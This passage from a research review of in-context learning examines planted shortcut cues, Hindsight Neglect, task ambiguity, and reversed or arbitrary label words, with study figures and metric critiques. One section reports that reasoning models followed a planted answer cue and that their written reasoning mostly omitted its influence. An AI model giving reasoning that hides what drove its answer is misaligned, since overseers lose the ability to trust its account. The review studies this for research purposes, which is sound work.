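Because few people would add "This is a shortcut." to half of their examples by accident, Tang and colleagues also tested style as a cue, using the English of Shakespeare or the Bible. Performance again dropped noticeably on the anti-shortcut test set. It is easy to create a style cue unintentionally, for example by taking complaints from formal letters and praise from social media, which links style to sentiment.

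Zhou and colleagues tested whether a topic can play the same role. They needed a measure that separates the effect of the topic from general accuracy. For each label i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy on texts with that label that contain the concept, minus its accuracy on texts with that label that don't. With two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the bias is

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

Suppose a model gets 98% of positive food reviews right and 94% of other positive reviews, but only 90% of negative food reviews and 95% of other negative ones. Then Δ₁ is 4, Δ₀ is −5 and the bias is 9 points. A positive value means mentioning food makes the model more likely to predict "positive". This can be hard to see in overall accuracy, because the extra correct answers on positive food reviews partly cancel the errors on negative ones.

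Each prompt to GPT-3.5 contained eight demonstrations. The concept always appeared with one sentiment in biased prompts, but not in balanced ones. Here are some of the resulting biases in percentage points, each averaged over three sets of demonstrations.

| Reviews and concept | Sentiment that goes with the concept | Balanced prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon shoes, size | negative | 0.95 | −2.64 |
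| Amazon shoes, style | positive | 11.58 | 12.56 |
| IMDB films, music | positive | 6.40 | 5.45 |
| Yelp, food | positive | 2.97 | 1.70 |
| CeBaB restaurants, food | positive | 0.66 | 3.24 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that biased prompts make the model rely more on the concept. The shift is in the expected direction in nine of twelve cases, going by the headings of their table, but it averages only about 1.2 points. For food in Yelp reviews, which is close to the example they use to explain the problem, the bias gets smaller. Average accuracy on texts with the concept falls from 76.80% to 76.42%. With only three sets of demonstrations per prompt, differences this small could partly reflect which examples the sets happened to contain.

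In the balanced column, GPT-3.5 still has a bias of 11.58 points for style in shoe reviews, which is more striking than the change. Either the model learned this association in training, or positive reviews that mention style are easier to classify for some other reason. In both cases the bias doesn't come from the demonstrations, so balancing them can't remove it.

Fine-tuning on biased data had a much larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on data in which every text about food was positive, its bias for food in the restaurant reviews went from −0.71 to 14.94 points. They suspect that a few examples in a prompt are not enough to form a strong shortcut. But one marked demonstration in eight was enough for the OPT models, so the number of examples can't be the whole reason.

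### Judging a bet by its outcome

In some tasks the misleading cue is part of the problem itself. One example is Hindsight Neglect, one of eleven winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The Hindsight Neglect prompt contains ten solved questions about whether someone was right to take a bet, followed by a new one.

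In one of the solved questions, Michael has a 91% chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9% chance of earning 5. The expected value of the bet is

0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −818.55 dollars.

Michael plays, loses 900 dollars, and the answer is N, meaning he made the wrong decision. In all ten examples the outcome agrees with the expected value, so people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. In the new question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, which gives an expected value of −46.70 dollars, but he happens to win. The correct answer is still N. A model that has learned "won means Y" will answer Y, even though every label in the prompt was correct.

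The smallest models scored near 50%. Beyond a certain amount of training, accuracy fell below chance in all the model families in the contest. According to McKenzie and colleagues, small models guess because they can neither calculate the expected value nor detect the pattern in the outcomes, while larger models detect the pattern and apply it consistently to questions that were chosen to contradict it. The jump between the two GPT-2 models in the sentiment experiments may have a similar cause.

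Accuracy rose again in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the task to Google's PaLM models, which scored 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion. They suggest that the largest models can do the real task and ignore the easier one that distracts medium-sized models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar pattern on the same task. Accuracy fell with each larger GPT-3 model and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

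Wei and colleagues also put one complete extra problem before the prompt, with its own ten examples and the correct answer to its final question. That answer is the only one among the 21 solved bets that breaks the pattern. Adding the extra problem raised the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.8% to 62.5%, but it barely helped the 8-billion model, and the largest model did slightly worse with it. Having the models write out their reasoning worked better. With the extra problem kept fixed, this raised accuracy from 14.0% to 56.5% for the 8-billion model and from 61.3% to 90.8% for the 62-billion one. This suggests that how well a model can do the real task affects how much it relies on the cue.

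It is less clear that the models learned the cue from the ten examples. People often judge decisions by how they turned out, and a model could have learned that habit from its training text. Asking about the same bets without any solved examples would help separate the two explanations.

### Biases that datasets already contain

All these experiments used cues that fit the demonstrations perfectly. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) looked instead at the correlations that standard datasets already contain and found that they were only a minor problem for in-context learning.

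The experiments used datasets for three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and answering questions about a passage. Each dataset has adversarial counterparts that lack the usual biases. For example, models trained on common inference datasets tend to assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. Such a model would wrongly accept that "The nurse thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the nurse". One of the adversarial datasets consists of pairs like this.

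Weber and colleagues compared RoBERTa models, which they or others had fine-tuned on such datasets, with LLaMA and Alpaca models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, which received a few examples in the prompt. They fitted a line through the origin,

score on adversarial data = β × score on ordinary data,

where β = 1 means that the biases do no harm. For the prompted models β was significantly closer to 1 than for the fine-tuned ones, though it stayed below 1. This comparison favours prompting somewhat, because people wrote some of the adversarial questions specifically to defeat earlier fine-tuned models.

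Because adversarial questions may be harder than ordinary ones, a second comparison uses adversarial test questions throughout and changes only the examples, from ordinary to adversarial. If the models were learning a bias from the ordinary examples, replacing them should improve accuracy. The change helped the fine-tuned models a lot and the prompted ones very little. In a statistical analysis of the prompted models, the kind of examples had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.72), while model size had a very large one.

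Assuming two groups of equal size, the published variances imply an average difference of about 0.3 points with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points, so the comparison could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the concept experiment with GPT-3.5. It also can't reveal a bias that a model brought from pretraining, since that would be present with either kind of example.

The natural explanation for the disagreement with Tang and colleagues is that a planted cue always matches the label, while ordinary biases are too weak to show in a few examples. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a word occurs in 5% of texts and appears with one label two thirds of the time. The chance that at least one of five random demonstrations contains it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the chance that at least two do is only about 2%. Most prompts therefore contain no evidence of the correlation,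 whereas a training set of 10,000 examples has about 500 that contain the word.

The strength of the correlation can't explain everything, though, because the biased prompts of Zhou and colleagues also contained a perfect correlation and GPT-3.5 hardly reacted. Their cue was much less conspicuous than the planted sentence. A reviewer can mention food in many ways and anywhere in the text, while the trigger consists of the same words each time, directly before the label. The losses of the OPT models were smallest when the trigger's position varied, which fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues also included an instruction and the phrase "The sentiment label is" in their prompts, while Tang and colleagues mostly used minimal templates. GPT-3.5 had also been trained to follow instructions, so it may have been better at sticking to sentiment.

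Settling the matter would require an experiment with one model and one test set that separately varies how reliably the cue correlates with the label and how conspicuous the cue is. Until then, the result of Weber and colleagues is reassuring for a handful of examples drawn at random from a standard dataset, but much less so for examples a user has written or selected by hand, because these can share a regularity the user never noticed.

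### Planted cues in newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the sentiment test on the leading models of 2026, and the closest tests on newer models use a different cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three models that write out their reasoning before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and a version of Gemini 2.0. Their prompt begins with easy multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the correct option. The final question comes from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the square may mark a wrong option.

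Across seven kinds of cue, including this one, the reasoning models switched to the suggested answer in roughly 10 to 30% of cases, although some models resisted particular cues. Without any cue, random variation changed 1 to 5% of answers. The 10 to 30% range covers all the cues together, so the square alone could have an effect anywhere in that range or outside it. Still, newer models can clearly follow irrelevant features of a prompt on questions they would otherwise answer correctly.

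Chua and Evans mainly wanted to know whether a model's reasoning mentions the cue's influence. When the square had changed the answer, QwQ's reasoning mentioned its influence 17% of the time, DeepSeek-R1's 25% and Gemini's 35%. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without this kind of training, was 3%. Most of the affected answers came with an explanation that left the cue out, so reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to find out whether it used a cue.

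*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) also uses a few-shot cue with squares, on a Gemma and a Llama model, and shows how hard the effect can be to measure. Both models often answered all the demonstrations before the final question, so a program that read only the first line mistook the answer to the first demonstration for the answer to the final question. For the original Llama model, counting these lists as no answer gives an estimate of 0.065, while excluding lists without an answer to the final question gives 0.539. This range is too wide to show much about how often the model follows the square.

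Examples can also weaken a shortcut. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predict students' grades from features such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Without examples, longer reasoning could lead a model to give more weight to sleep and stress and less to study, which made its predictions worse. With examples of real students and their grades, all the models made smaller errors, and their predictions followed study hours more closely. These examples were representative, so they corrected a wrong assumption the model started with.

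Following the square may not be a mistake. In one case Gemini worked out that a different option was correct but chose the marked one, reasoning that the user wanted it to follow the format of the examples. The square had been next to the right answer in every example, and nothing showed that it was irrelevant. If the user had meant the squares to mark the answers, a model that ignored them would have misunderstood the prompt.

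## Examples that fit two tasks, and what a task description decides

The four reviews in the small prompt above fit two tasks equally well, judging sentiment and detecting mentions of food. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts like this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* to find out which rule GPT-3 models follow when two fit the examples equally well, and what makes them switch.

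### Prompts with two correct rules

Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be two yes-or-no features of a text x, such as whether a review is positive and whether it is about a film. In every demonstration the features agree with each other and with the label:

y = h₁(x) = h₂(x)

The features h₁ and h₂ predict different labels for every test item, so the model's answer shows which feature it uses. Each feature's score is the share of test items on which the answer matches that feature's label. With two labels, the two scores add up to 100%. A model with no preference scores about 50% on both. So does a model that gives every item the same label, because the test set is balanced.

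Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, eight labeled "1" and eight labeled "0", and no instruction. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test items and averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations. They compared davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

On film and restaurant reviews, both models strongly preferred sentiment to most other features. When the alternative was whether the review contained a certain word ("food" or "nice"), sentiment determined 95.5% of davinci's answers and 97.8% of text-davinci-002's. When it was whether the review ended with an exclamation mark, the figures were 98.3% and 99.1%. The models therefore mostly avoided the input-cue shortcut, even without a task description or words like "positive" to guide them. OPT-13B did much worse with the planted sentence in Tang and colleagues' experiments,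 but it is less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, and a repeated sentence is more conspicuous than one word.

The labels were not completely neutral, though, because positive reviews always had the label "1" and negative ones "0", as is conventional. Pan and colleagues had varied their label assignments because of such associations. Swapping the two numbers would show how much the convention helped.

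A broad topic drew predictions away from sentiment much more than a single word did. When all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants, davinci followed sentiment on only 56.1% of test items, compared with 92.4% for text-davinci-002. On natural language inference, davinci followed the standard task on 31.9% of items and text-davinci-002 on 66.1%. On the other items, davinci used features such as the genre of the text or the number of shared words. Neither model had a clear preference on a dataset of toxic comments.

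### Moving a model to the other rule

A preference for sentiment is only useful to people who want sentiment. Si and colleagues therefore tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature, each on its own:

- an instruction that describes the feature and what "1" and "0" mean
- label words related to the feature, such as "short" and "long"
- a sentence after each demonstration's text that explains the label by the feature
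- separating examples, which replace half of the demonstrations and in which the two features disagree and the label follows the intended one

The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature, in per cent.

| Texts and alternative feature | No change | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, film or restaurant | 7.6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
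| Reviews, length | 1.4 | 18.9 | 72.3 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Reviews, final punctuation | 0.9 | about 15 | 3.4 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| Inference, genre | 34.1 | 75.8 | 96.6 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Inference, shared words | 39.2 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| Questions on a passage, question word | 20.3 | 16.5 | 99.9 | 60.6 | 31.1 |

An instruction was enough to switch the model from sentiment to topic, but one for punctuation hardly worked, even though it stated the rule explicitly. Eight separating examples did even less for punctuation, raising the share from 0.9% to 2.0%. Explanations seem to have worked better, at 49.5%, but a model that always gave the same label would score about the same.

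Si and colleagues attribute the failures partly to strong existing preferences and partly to features that have little to do with meaning, which may be hard for models to recognise. The results for shared words support the second explanation, because the model had only a moderate preference for the standard task there, yet none of the four methods changed that preference much.

Averaged over all datasets, the instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of the alternative feature by 24.2 points, about as much as label words did (24.4). For davinci, the instruction lowered use of that feature by 2.4 points, while label words raised it by 15.6 and separating examples by 18.6. A written description is evidently little help to a model that has not learned to follow instructions.

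The label-word condition sometimes included a tiny task description, so the label words may not account for all of its success. Where a feature was hard to name in a single word, Si and colleagues put a short question before the label. To point the model to the question word, for example, they wrote "Question word?" and used the labels "be" and "do". Even with these questions, the condition raised the share to 99.9%, while a full sentence of instruction lowered it slightly.

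### What Bayes' rule predicts

Bayes' rule helps to explain why descriptions matter so much for these prompts. Write T₁ for the sentiment task, T₂ for the food task, I for the description and label words, and D for the demonstrations. Then

P(T₁ | I, D) / P(T₂ | I, D) = [P(T₁ | I) / P(T₂ | I)] × [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)]

The left side is the odds of one task against the other, given the whole prompt. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend on the description, the label words and what the model learned in training. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one task explains the demonstrations than the other.

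Suppose, as an invented example, that people mislabel 10% of their examples, whichever task they have in mind. In the four reviews from the small prompt, food and praise always occur together, so each label is correct under both tasks and has probability 0.9 under each. The likelihood ratio is (0.9 / 0.9)⁴ = 1, and forty reviews of the same kind would also give a ratio of 1. The examples therefore leave the prior odds unchanged, at 9 to 1 in favour of sentiment if a clear description sets them there, or at 1 to 1 if there is no description and the model has no preference.

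Now the user adds the complaint about the cold curry and labels it "negative". This label is correct for the sentiment task, where it has probability 0.9, and an error for the food task, where it has probability 0.1. The odds are therefore multiplied by 9. In this invented example, one separating example is worth as much as a clear description:

| Demonstrations | No description | Clear description |
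|---|---|---|
| Four reviews that fit both tasks | 1 to 1 (50%) | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| The same and one separating review | 9 to 1 (90%) | 81 to 1 (98.8%) |
| The same and two separating reviews | 81 to 1 (98.8%) | 729 to 1 (99.9%) |

More generally, if a share ε of the labels is wrong, a separating example multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε. This factor is only 2.3 at 30% noise, and it is 1 at 50%, the noise level that random labels produce in a two-class task. Arbitrary labels leave the factor unchanged, but they remove the evidence for the sentiment task that the words "positive" and "negative" provided, so they could make the input-cue shortcut more likely when the examples are confounded.

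Real models do not update their odds this neatly. With 10% noise, eight separating examples should multiply the odds in favor of punctuation by 9⁸, or about 43 million, yet text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment on 98% of the punctuation items after eight such examples. A Bayesian reasoner would do this only if its prior odds against punctuation were more than 43 million to 1. More plausibly, the model did not consider the punctuation rule at all, or it does not weigh examples in this way. Bayes' rule explains why confounded examples can't identify the task, but it does not reliably predict how many separating examples a model needs.

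### The case for minimal descriptions

People who favour minimal descriptions want to stop the model from recalling a known task, so that it has to use the demonstrations. Symbol tuning, which includes training on arbitrary labels without instructions, relies on this idea. Yoo and colleagues found that detailed descriptions made models less sensitive to the labels, which also supports it.

The advantage is greatest when the familiar interpretation is wrong, as with the hospital's letters about test results. Suppose the word "positive" gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of sentiment, and 10% of labels are wrong. A cheerful letter about a negative test, labelled "negative", would only make the odds even. With meaningless labels and no task description, the same letter would give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the right task.

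*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes a similar effect in programming, where models did better on some problems after the wording became vaguer. Specific terms and variable names had led the models to memorised but incorrect solutions. In one set of improved cases, 27% came from changed variable names and another 27% from more general terminology. These percentages don't measure how often vaguer wording helps, because they include only cases that improved.

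Removing the description doesn't necessarily remove the model's preference. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and models pairs of sentences without any demonstrations. In some prompts, an irrelevant remark replaced the instruction, so nothing specified the task. When the remark was about Middle English, people's answers matched the inference task 79% of the time. The figures for four models ranged from 67% for GPT-3.5 to 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, two smaller models trained on many written instructions. Both people and models seem to fall back on a familiar task when the prompt doesn't specify one. Without a description, the prior odds therefore depend on the model's training and may be far from 1 to 1.

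### The case against minimal descriptions

When the examples fit two tasks and the task description is minimal, the model's biases determine which task it performs, unless the user adds an example that fits only one of the tasks or uses meaningful label words.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called AmbiBench. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label, X or Y. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. Each prompt contained one labelled example of each class and a new sentence to classify, and either feature could explain the examples' labels. The instruction either described the relevant feature or gave only the output format. With only the output format, people and many models were right about half the time. With the full instruction, people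 made almost no errors, and the best models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Davinci and most of the other models did much worse, which agrees with what Si and colleagues found about instructions.

People were right every time on one task without being told the relevant feature, which was whether the sentence contained a negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially salient. This preference happened to match the intended task, just as GPT-3's preference for sentiment would match what most people want when they classify reviews.

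In another experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave no instruction and varied the features independently over up to 20 examples, so the examples gradually identified the task. They compared the models with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until an example distinguishes the two rules and then makes no errors. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but every model did much worse than the ideal learner. Examples can therefore replace a description, though models use them inefficiently.

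Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and did better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. The model seems to have learned to use the examples that distinguish between two rules, although all six tasks used similar artificial sentences.

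Ordinary examples often fail to separate two rules when the features are correlated. Suppose that 90% of a user's reviews either mention food and contain praise or do neither. The chance that four randomly chosen reviews include no example that separates the rules is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 16 reviews, it is about 19%. A user who notices the correlation can deliberately add an example that separates the rules, but a task description also protects against correlations that nobody has noticed.

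A task description can also fail to determine which task a model performs. Webson and colleagues wrote misleading instructions that asked for a different task, and chose sentence pairs for which the two tasks had opposite answers. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question. T0++ and GPT-4 answered as if asked whether one sentence followed from the other, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 did so 60% of the time. These figures are rough because each instruction was tested on only five sentence pairs. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did.

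### Which parts of a description matter

A short description can identify a task. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) divided the task definitions in a large collection into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input and definitions of the labels. They removed one or more kinds at a time and retrained the models on hundreds of tasks after each removal. Every prompt also contained two demonstrations. The table gives two models' Rouge-L scores on new classification tasks. Rouge-L compares the words of an answer with those of the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

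| Definition | Text kept | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 60.20 | 70.82 |
| No description of the input | 67% | 64.69 | 64.94 |
| No additional details | 56% | 62.01 | 66.70 |
| No label information | 80% | 55.14 | 55.30 |
| No definition | 0% | 53.52 | 55.64 |
| Only basic facts about the task and a list of labels | – | 59.27 | 73.43 |

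Removing the label information lowered T5-XL's score by 15.5 points and made the remaining 80% of the definition useless. A short form with the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and possible labels did slightly better than the full definition. Removing descriptions of the input improved T5-Large's score but lowered T5-XL's by 5.9 points on these tasks, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that these descriptions are unnecessary holds for T5-Large but not for T5-XL. Larger models may make more use of the whole definition.

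The effect also depended on whether the models had seen the label words in training. With new label words, removing the list of labels lowered scores by 15.85 points, and removing their definitions lowered them by 6.09. With familiar ones, removing the list made no difference, but removing the definitions lowered scores by 13.21 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that definitions help a model distinguish the meanings one label has in different tasks. If so, the most useful instruction for the hospital would be a sentence explaining what "positive" means, rather than a longer description of the letters.

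Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, changed the parts of a prompt without retraining. They tested ten models on eight classification and two generation datasets. Besides a task description and four demonstrations, their full prompt had a short question after each input, such as which emotion a tweet expresses. They call this an inline instruction. These are average scores for four of the models:

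| Prompt | GPT2-xl (1.5 billion) | Llama-7B | OPT-30B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 | 49.1 |
| With task description | 30.4 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 55.9 |
| With inline instructions | 37.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 61.7 |
| With both | 40.7 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 64.5 |
| With random words in place of both | 40.4 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 48.2 |

GPT2-xl gained 12.6 points from real instructions and almost as much from random words, so hardly any of its gain came from the meaning of the instructions. Llama-2-70B gained 15.4 points from real instructions but nothing from random words. A finding that the content of a task description is unimportant to a small model may therefore not hold for a larger one.

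Formatting the demonstrations and the query differently can also lower scores. When Shivagunde and colleagues removed the inline instruction from the demonstrations but kept it after the query, Llama-2-70B's score fell from 64.5 to 35.1. With no inline instructions at all, it scored 55.9, so most of the loss came from the mismatch. Someone who shortens a prompt should shorten the demonstrations and the query in the same way.

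The experiments on labels and inputs are harder to interpret. Incorrect labels from the usual set lowered most models' scores by 0 to 6 points, but lowered Llama-2-70B's by 18.6. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2-70B's score from 64.5 to 50.5, while GPT2-xl's rose slightly. When random words replaced the labels, nearly every model scored close to zero. This result is not evidence against arbitrary labels, because Shivagunde and colleagues still counted only the original labels as correct, so a model that had learned the new words perfectly would also have scored zero.

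These two studies show which parts of a description help with ordinary tasks, but neither used confounded examples. The importance of label information is consistent with the strong effect of label words on GPT-3.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Si and colleagues' experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent comparison uses ordinary examples and somewhat older, fairly small models. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that described the task and listed the labels, using Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. When the label with the higher probability was taken as the answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 averaged 69.21% on film reviews with minimal prompts and 85.37% with instructions. But on AG News, instructions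 made all the base models less accurate.

Adding two examples per class removed much of the disadvantage of minimal prompts. In instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, the examples raised accuracy on film reviews from 84.76% to 95.1%. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that the kind of prompt made little difference until the last layers. The models apparently represented the task similarly with or without a description, and leaving the description out mainly affected their output. If so, a minimal description may fail at its main purpose here, which is to prevent a model from recognising a familiar task.

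A model's answers also often don't reveal that a prompt allows more than one interpretation. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on short programming problems whose descriptions left out necessary information. Answers varied 2.79 times as much as with the complete descriptions. But on 50.3 to 73.0% of the incomplete problems, depending on the model and the dataset, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically. These prompts contained a description rather than confounded examples, but a user who repeats a confounded prompt might also get the same answer every time and wrongly conclude that the task was clear.

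## Unrelated and reversed label words at inference

A user can rename the classes to "foo" and "bar", or reverse the usual label words, without training the model. The model then has to work out from the demonstrations what each label means, and models differ widely in how well they do this.

### Reversed labels and model size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues tested both unrelated and reversed label words on five model families. These were OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT (trained to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on program code), and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class and marked the texts and labels only with "Input" and "Output".

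When the demonstrations' labels are reversed, the test labels keep their usual meaning. A model that follows the demonstrations perfectly scores 0%, and one that relies on the usual meaning keeps its normal accuracy. Averaged over the two-class datasets, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed mapping on about three quarters of the test items. PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31%. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance level, and no Flan-PaLM model fell significantly below chance.

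Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels emerges as models get larger, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They count all GPT-3 models as small, including davinci with about 175 billion parameters, because davinci behaves like the small ones. The argument is therefore circular, since they define size partly by the ability to reverse labels. OpenAI also never published the size of text-davinci-002. Davinci performed at chance on two of the datasets even with correct labels, so it had no above-chance performance there to reverse. On one dataset, which separates subjective from objective sentences, accuracy dropped in small models too, possibly because models associate those two words less firmly with particular sentences than they do "positive" and "negative".

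### Labels without a meaning

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On the inference dataset RTE, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and did much better with 540 billion. The two smaller Codex models were also near chance on RTE and on a hate speech dataset, while the largest, code-davinci-002, scored over 80%. Smaller models could handle easier tasks, and even the smallest InstructGPT model classified 80% of film reviews correctly.

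That accuracy was fragile, though. The table gives the four InstructGPT models' percentage accuracy with arbitrary labels when the demonstrations and test reviews come from the same collection and when they come from different ones.

| Demonstrations | Test reviews | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
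| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

Both collections consist of sentences from film reviews, so the distribution shift is mild, but the smallest model still drops to about chance. There is no matching test with ordinary label words, so we can't tell whether renaming the labels made the small models fragile or they would have failed anyway.

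With code-davinci-002, numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar" as labels, and Wei and colleagues found no consistent difference between any of these and the usual label words. Average accuracy across six simple templates ranged from 77.9 to 87.7%. The smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets tested when the template named the task, for instance with "Review" and "Sentiment" in place of "Input" and "Output", while the largest was hardly affected. Wei and colleagues suspect that such words encourage a small model to rely on prior knowledge. If so, arbitrary labels should be paired with a minimal task description in small models.

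Reversed label words hurt performance more than unrelated ones. When reversed prompts were scored by the reversed labels, models almost always did worse than with "foo" and "bar", and text-curie-001 did up to 74 points worse on film reviews.

Instruction tuning seems to improve learning from demonstrations, but also to strengthen reliance on the usual meanings of label words when those words are familiar. With arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was on average 9.6 points more accurate than the PaLM model of the same size. It was 28 points more accurate on film reviews but 23 points less accurate at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. With reversed labels, every Flan-PaLM model followed the labels' usual meanings more than its PaLM counterpart did.

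One further experiment removes almost everything a model could know beforehand. Each input is a list of whole numbers between 1 and 1000, and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N > t

The prompt doesn't include the weights or the threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above. But PaLM-540B did no better than PaLM-8B, so size alone doesn't seem to produce this kind of learning. A standard statistical classifier beat all of these models.

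### An override rate of exactly zero

A later study, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), appears to contradict the results on reversed labels. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets and reports that none of their predictions overrode the usual meaning of the labels. He concludes that small models cannot learn a reversed mapping from a prompt.

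Write f(x) for the model's answer, y*(x) for the correct label in its usual sense, and φ for the map that reverses the labels. Krishna Kumar computes four quantities:

- accuracy, the share of answers with f(x) = y*(x)
- prior alignment, the share that agree with the model's answer without demonstrations
- prompt alignment, the share with f(x) = φ(y*(x)) when the demonstrations are reversed
- the semantic override rate, the share with both f(x) = y*(x) and f(x) = φ(y*(x))

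The last rate is always zero, because it counts answers that equal both the correct label and its replacement, and φ changes every label. It therefore can't distinguish a model that follows the reversed demonstrations perfectly from one that ignores them or guesses. Krishna Kumar's introduction describes the rate as the share of predictions that are correct under the reversed mapping, but that is prompt alignment, a sensible measure that is far from zero. The table below gives the results for film reviews, in per cent. Its last column is 100 minus the accuracy, because there are two classes and Krishna Kumar excludes answers that match neither label.

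| Model | Accuracy, 8 correct labels | Accuracy, 1 reversed | Accuracy, 4 reversed | Accuracy, 8 reversed | Follows the reversed mapping, 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 39.1 |
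| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruct | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 33.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 37.0 |

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B follows the reversed mapping on most reviews after only eight demonstrations. Accuracy is still falling at eight demonstrations in every model, and Wei and colleagues used 32 for two classes. Krishna Kumar also kept an instruction in the prompt to give the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which supports the usual meaning of the labels. The metric fully explains the zero, and the small number of demonstrations and the instruction probably explain much of the remaining difference. Size may also contribute, but its effect in this table is inconsistent: the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model is less affected by reversal than either the smaller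 or the larger one.

Krishna Kumar describes the models' answers as incoherent, matching neither the labels' usual meaning nor the demonstrations. With two classes, every counted answer must match exactly one of these, though a score near 50% could come from guessing or from following the demonstrations on about half of the reviews. The description fits better with four classes, where an answer can match neither. On AG News, where each topic name moved one place along a cycle, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the usual label in 43.9% of cases, the demonstrated one in 20.8%, and something else in 35.3%.

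The two Llama-3.1 models are the same size, but only one is instruction-tuned. With eight demonstrations with reversed labels, the tuned model's answers stayed closer to the labels' usual meanings on six of the eight datasets, which agrees with the Flan-PaLM results.

### One label for everything, or a random nonsense word for each

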